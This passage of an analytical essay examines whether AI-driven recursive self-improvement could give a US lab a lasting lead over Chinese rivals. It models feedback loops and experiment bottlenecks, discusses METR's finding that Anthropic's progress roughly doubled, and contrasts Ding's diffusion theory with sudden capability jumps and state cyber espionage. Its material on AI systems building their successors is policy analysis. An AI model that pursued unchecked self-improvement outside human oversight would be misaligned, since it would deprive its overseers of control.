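The paper covers a single developer, but the same reasoning works for two. Suppose that twice the research effort improves methods twice as fast, and that methods twice as efficient are twice as hard to improve further. Then

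growth rate of methods ∝ people and chips × *A*^(*s* − 1)

where *A* is the efficiency the developer has already reached. Give two developers the same people and chips, but let the leader's methods be three times as efficient. With *s* = 0.56, the leader's methods improve at only 3^(−0.44) ≈ 0.62 times the follower's rate, so the follower catches up even if nothing leaks. With *s* = 1.2, they improve 3^0.2 ≈ 1.25 times as fast, and the gap keeps widening.

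The value of 0.56 follows from Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures. They set the first factor to 1 because research effort and the efficiency of methods have both been growing about threefold a year. Each 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which makes the third factor 6.5. The loop therefore sustains itself if each additional ECI point raises research effort by at least 1 / 6.5, or about 15 percent.

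Anthropic's engineers estimated in spring 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. Its models had by then gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so each point was worth

ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9 percent, and *s* is 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains, which would make the loop weaker still. But they also think that each point is worth more than it used to be, so an average over the whole period understates the present strength.

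A loop below the threshold can still help the leader a lot. Suppose the leader has twice as many researchers and twice as much compute for experiments as its rival, and no methods spread between them. In the long run, the leader's methods become 2^(1/(1 − *s*)) times as efficient as the rival's. This is a factor of 2 without feedback (*s* = 0), nearly 5 at *s* = 0.56, and 32 at *s* = 0.8. An advantage that large would take years to build, and a leak could end it much sooner.

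### Waiting for experiments

An AI system doing research can write a program in minutes, but it still has to wait for experiments to run. Suppose a project takes ten days, six for thinking and programming and four for running experiments. If AI does the thinking and programming ten times faster, the project takes 4.6 days. Even if AI does that part instantly, the project still takes four days, so it can't get more than 2.5 times faster without more chips or experiments that need less compute.

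This limit could matter a lot, because OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10 percent for final training runs. Better researchers can get by with fewer experiments because they test fewer bad ideas. Nobody knows how many fewer, and the one attempt to measure this that Cunningham and colleagues cite was inconclusive.

Training compute can also become a limit if the best methods pay off only in large models. In an extreme example from the paper, capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the company's methods and *T* is its training compute. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better methods add nothing until the company gets more chips.

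AI may also improve only some parts of the work. A program that uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can get at most twice as fast. Progress would then come in spurts, each of which widens the lead for a while and then runs out.

### What the loop does to chips, data and secrets

This kind of feedback makes chips more valuable, because they can then run AI researchers as well as experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Revenue creates a slower feedback loop, in which better models earn more money to buy chips. The United States starts well ahead in this second loop. American firms spent $490 billion on AI in 2025 and Chinese firms $98 billion, according to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026).

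Data matters less for skills that software can check, but it may become the scarcest input for other skills. A model that improves itself quickly at programming could still have to wait for laboratory results or experts' judgement, and neither country has a monopoly on those.

Secrets as a whole gain the most value, because the lead can keep growing only if most discoveries stay inside the leading company. A rival may discover any one secret sooner, though, because its AI is looking too. Stealing the model weights would also give the thief the AI systems that do the research.

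### The case for followers

Fogelson and colleagues start from nearly the opposite situation. They assume the leader increases its training spending exponentially, while the follower spends the same amount every year. The follower still improves, because hardware gets cheaper and methods spread. They call such a follower's models "meek" and ask whether they can eventually catch up with the leader's.

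As an example, let the leader's effective compute grow 15-fold a year and the follower's fourfold, a factor of three from shared methods and the rest from cheaper hardware. Both start level. Excess loss, the part of a model's prediction error that more compute can remove, falls as C^(−0.093), the rate that Gundlach and colleagues measured for small transformers. After *t* years, as a share of the starting error, the gap is

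4^(−0.093*t*) − 15^(−0.093*t*)

On the ECI, the same two developers drift apart by 6.5 × ln(15/4) ≈ 8.6 points a year:

| Years | Leader's remaining error | Follower's remaining error | Gap in error | Gap in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 88% | 10% | 9 |
| 5 | 28% | 52% | 24% | 43 |
| 10 | 8% | 28% | 19% | 86 |
| 20 | 1% | 8% | 7% | 172 |

The gap in error grows for about five and a half years and then fades away. The gap in ECI points never stops growing. (No one should take 172 points as a forecast.)

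The gap closes like this on every measure that has a maximum. If a measure has no maximum, Fogelson and colleagues show that the gap closes only if the measure rises more slowly than ln(ln(*C*)), which increases by just 3 percent when compute *C* goes from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The leader keeps an advantage on any measure that responds more strongly to compute.

Whether a short lead lasts therefore depends on the measure, and the right measure depends on what a state wants the model for. If a contract goes to whoever has the better model, even a tiny difference in error can decide who gets it. If a follower's model will eventually be just as useful, the follower still gets it later. In the example, the follower takes 9.8 years to reach the level that the leader reaches in five.

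How quickly the follower catches up depends heavily on the spread of methods. If the follower gained only from cheaper hardware, its effective compute would grow by a third each year instead of fourfold, and it would need 96 years instead of 20 to bring its remaining error down to 8 percent. Fogelson and colleagues point out that convergence still happens in the long run as long as some progress is shared, but a century is too long to matter to any government.

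China is also a much stronger follower than this one. Its developers find methods of their own and keep increasing their training compute.

### How much AI speeds up research now

By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. More code does not necessarily mean faster progress, because a company can produce a lot of code it doesn't need.

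METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the progress itself. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying data on unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

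The estimate is fragile. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The tests also mostly have clear right answers, and outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

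A government that relied on public statements would have been slightly behind. In August, Anthropic wrote in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

If American companies alone had sped up, the Chinese lag should have grown. If the lag was five and a half months in October 2025 and American progress then doubled in pace, by mid-July 2026 it would have been about seven and a half months if Chinese progress continued at its old pace, and under three if Chinese progress doubled too. With a speed-up of 1.4 times instead of 2, the lag would have been six and a half months or four, respectively. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind when it came out that July, give or take a month or so, so Chinese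 developers had evidently sped up too. However, this comparison covers only released models, and a self-reinforcing lead would show up first in the models that a company keeps to itself.

### What informed people expect

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks a doubling is a much bigger change than it sounds. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Chips provide much of the growth in effective compute, and their growth has not sped up, so the whole increase would have to come from faster improvement in methods. At the growth rates used above, effective compute would have to grow 225-fold (15²) a year instead of 15-fold. Chips would still contribute a factor of five, so methods would have to improve 45-fold a year instead of threefold.

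Cotra, using more cautious numbers, supposes that methods are improving two to three times as fast as before. If researchers' work and experiments matter equally, and experiments haven't sped up, researchers would have to be working four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times because ideas are getting harder to find. In an informal survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about twelvefold. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year.

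The survey deserves little weight. 凤凰网's *AI加速自身发展，研究称Anthropic模型改进速度近乎翻倍* (2026) reports that METR considers its figures unreliable, and that AI can't yet make important contributions to the most critical stages of training entirely on its own. But suppose that the speed-up really did rise from fourfold in spring to twelvefold in autumn, while the models gained the 7 ECI points that the frontier normally gains in half a year. Each point would then have added

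ln(3) / 7 ≈ 0.16

or 16 percent, just above the threshold for a self-sustaining loop. If researchers' work is only half of research effort, as in Cotra's calculation, the figure drops to 8 percent, well below it. The present evidence is too weak to show which side of the threshold Anthropic is on.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) sides with Cotra and stresses that METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Cunningham and colleagues are more doubtful. They expect acceleration to come first in narrow skills that software can check, and think it might never spread to the rest of the economy. They also mention local political opposition, which stopped at least 20 American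 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

In August 2025, before most of this evidence existed, METR asked forecasters whether the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median AI expert gave it a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting events) gave it 8 percent.

### Diffusion instead of invention

All of this assumes that the best model brings the most power. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes this in the 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Ding argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, make a country powerful when they spread through its whole economy. That spread takes decades and depends more on ordinary engineers than on a few brilliant inventors.

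Ding's best example is Germany in the late nineteenth century, which dominated synthetic dyes and other chemicals, the most advanced science-based industry of the time. But the United States became the leading economy, which Ding credits to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American industry. American colleges trained large numbers of mechanical engineers who could use them. In the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. Ding argues that it didn't because American firms adopted computers more widely and had more software engineers to help them. Ding explains Britain's earlier rise similarly, through mechanics who spread iron machinery.

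Three cases are a small sample, and each has other explanations. The United States also had a huge domestic market and cheap raw materials, and Japan had a financial crash. The cases are still a useful warning against treating the most glamorous industry as the decisive one.

Some analysts conclude that the United States is pursuing the wrong goal. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticises Washington's fixation on chips, cloud computing and models, and points to China's "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy. China aims for more than 70 percent AI penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, targets that Rhodium calls vague. JPMorganChase says that the United States is betting on frontier AI while China is betting on adoption, and that China pays less than half as much for electricity. It also warns that China is gaining in the areas where gains are hardest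 to reverse.

But Ding's theory doesn't automatically favour China, because Ding argued in earlier work that China is worse at spreading new technologies through its economy than at inventing them. Targets and cheap models aren't evidence that this has changed. Rhodium also thinks China's strategy depends on selling to foreign markets, which other countries could close.

Armed forces adopt slowly too. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, cites reports that American planners prepared operations against Iran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that was then 20 months old. Certifying a model for such work can take more than a year. What counts in a conflict is roughly

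age of the technology in use = national lag + time to deploy

A country at the frontier that takes 20 months to deploy a model will fight with older technology than a rival that is five months behind but deploys in 12. So far, according to JPMorganChase, AI has brought small gains in intelligence, logistics and planning that add up over time, but no decisive shift in the military balance.

### When a jump comes before diffusion

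An AI that finds software flaws needs only a few operators to have an effect, whereas electricity had to spread through factories before it changed an economy. Although JPMorganChase emphasizes adoption, it says that a model like Claude Mythos could widen differences in capability "overnight". Recursive self-improvement would need even less diffusion, because the technology would have to spread only within the company that made it.

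AI could also reduce the need for trained workers, the constraint that Ding's history depends on. Machine tools spread slowly partly because mechanics took time to train. A sufficiently capable AI could do the skilled work itself, and a company could run thousands of copies as soon as it had the chips. Diffusion would then depend more on computing power, where the United States leads. Regulation, old equipment and distrustful managers would still slow diffusion.

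Graylin replies that a software advantage is short-lived and hard to use. Unless a state is willing to launch an untested, all-out attack, its lead could disappear within weeks or months, and an attack would invite devastating retaliation. The UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests fit the claim that such a lead is short-lived. Moonshot's October model did as well in them as Anthropic's best model had in June.

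Four months is still long enough to copy a rival's secret files or plant hidden access in its networks, and neither requires open war. A state that did either would still have the files or the access after the rival caught up. The rival could use the same four months to repair its systems, but only if it had access to a model good enough to find the flaws.
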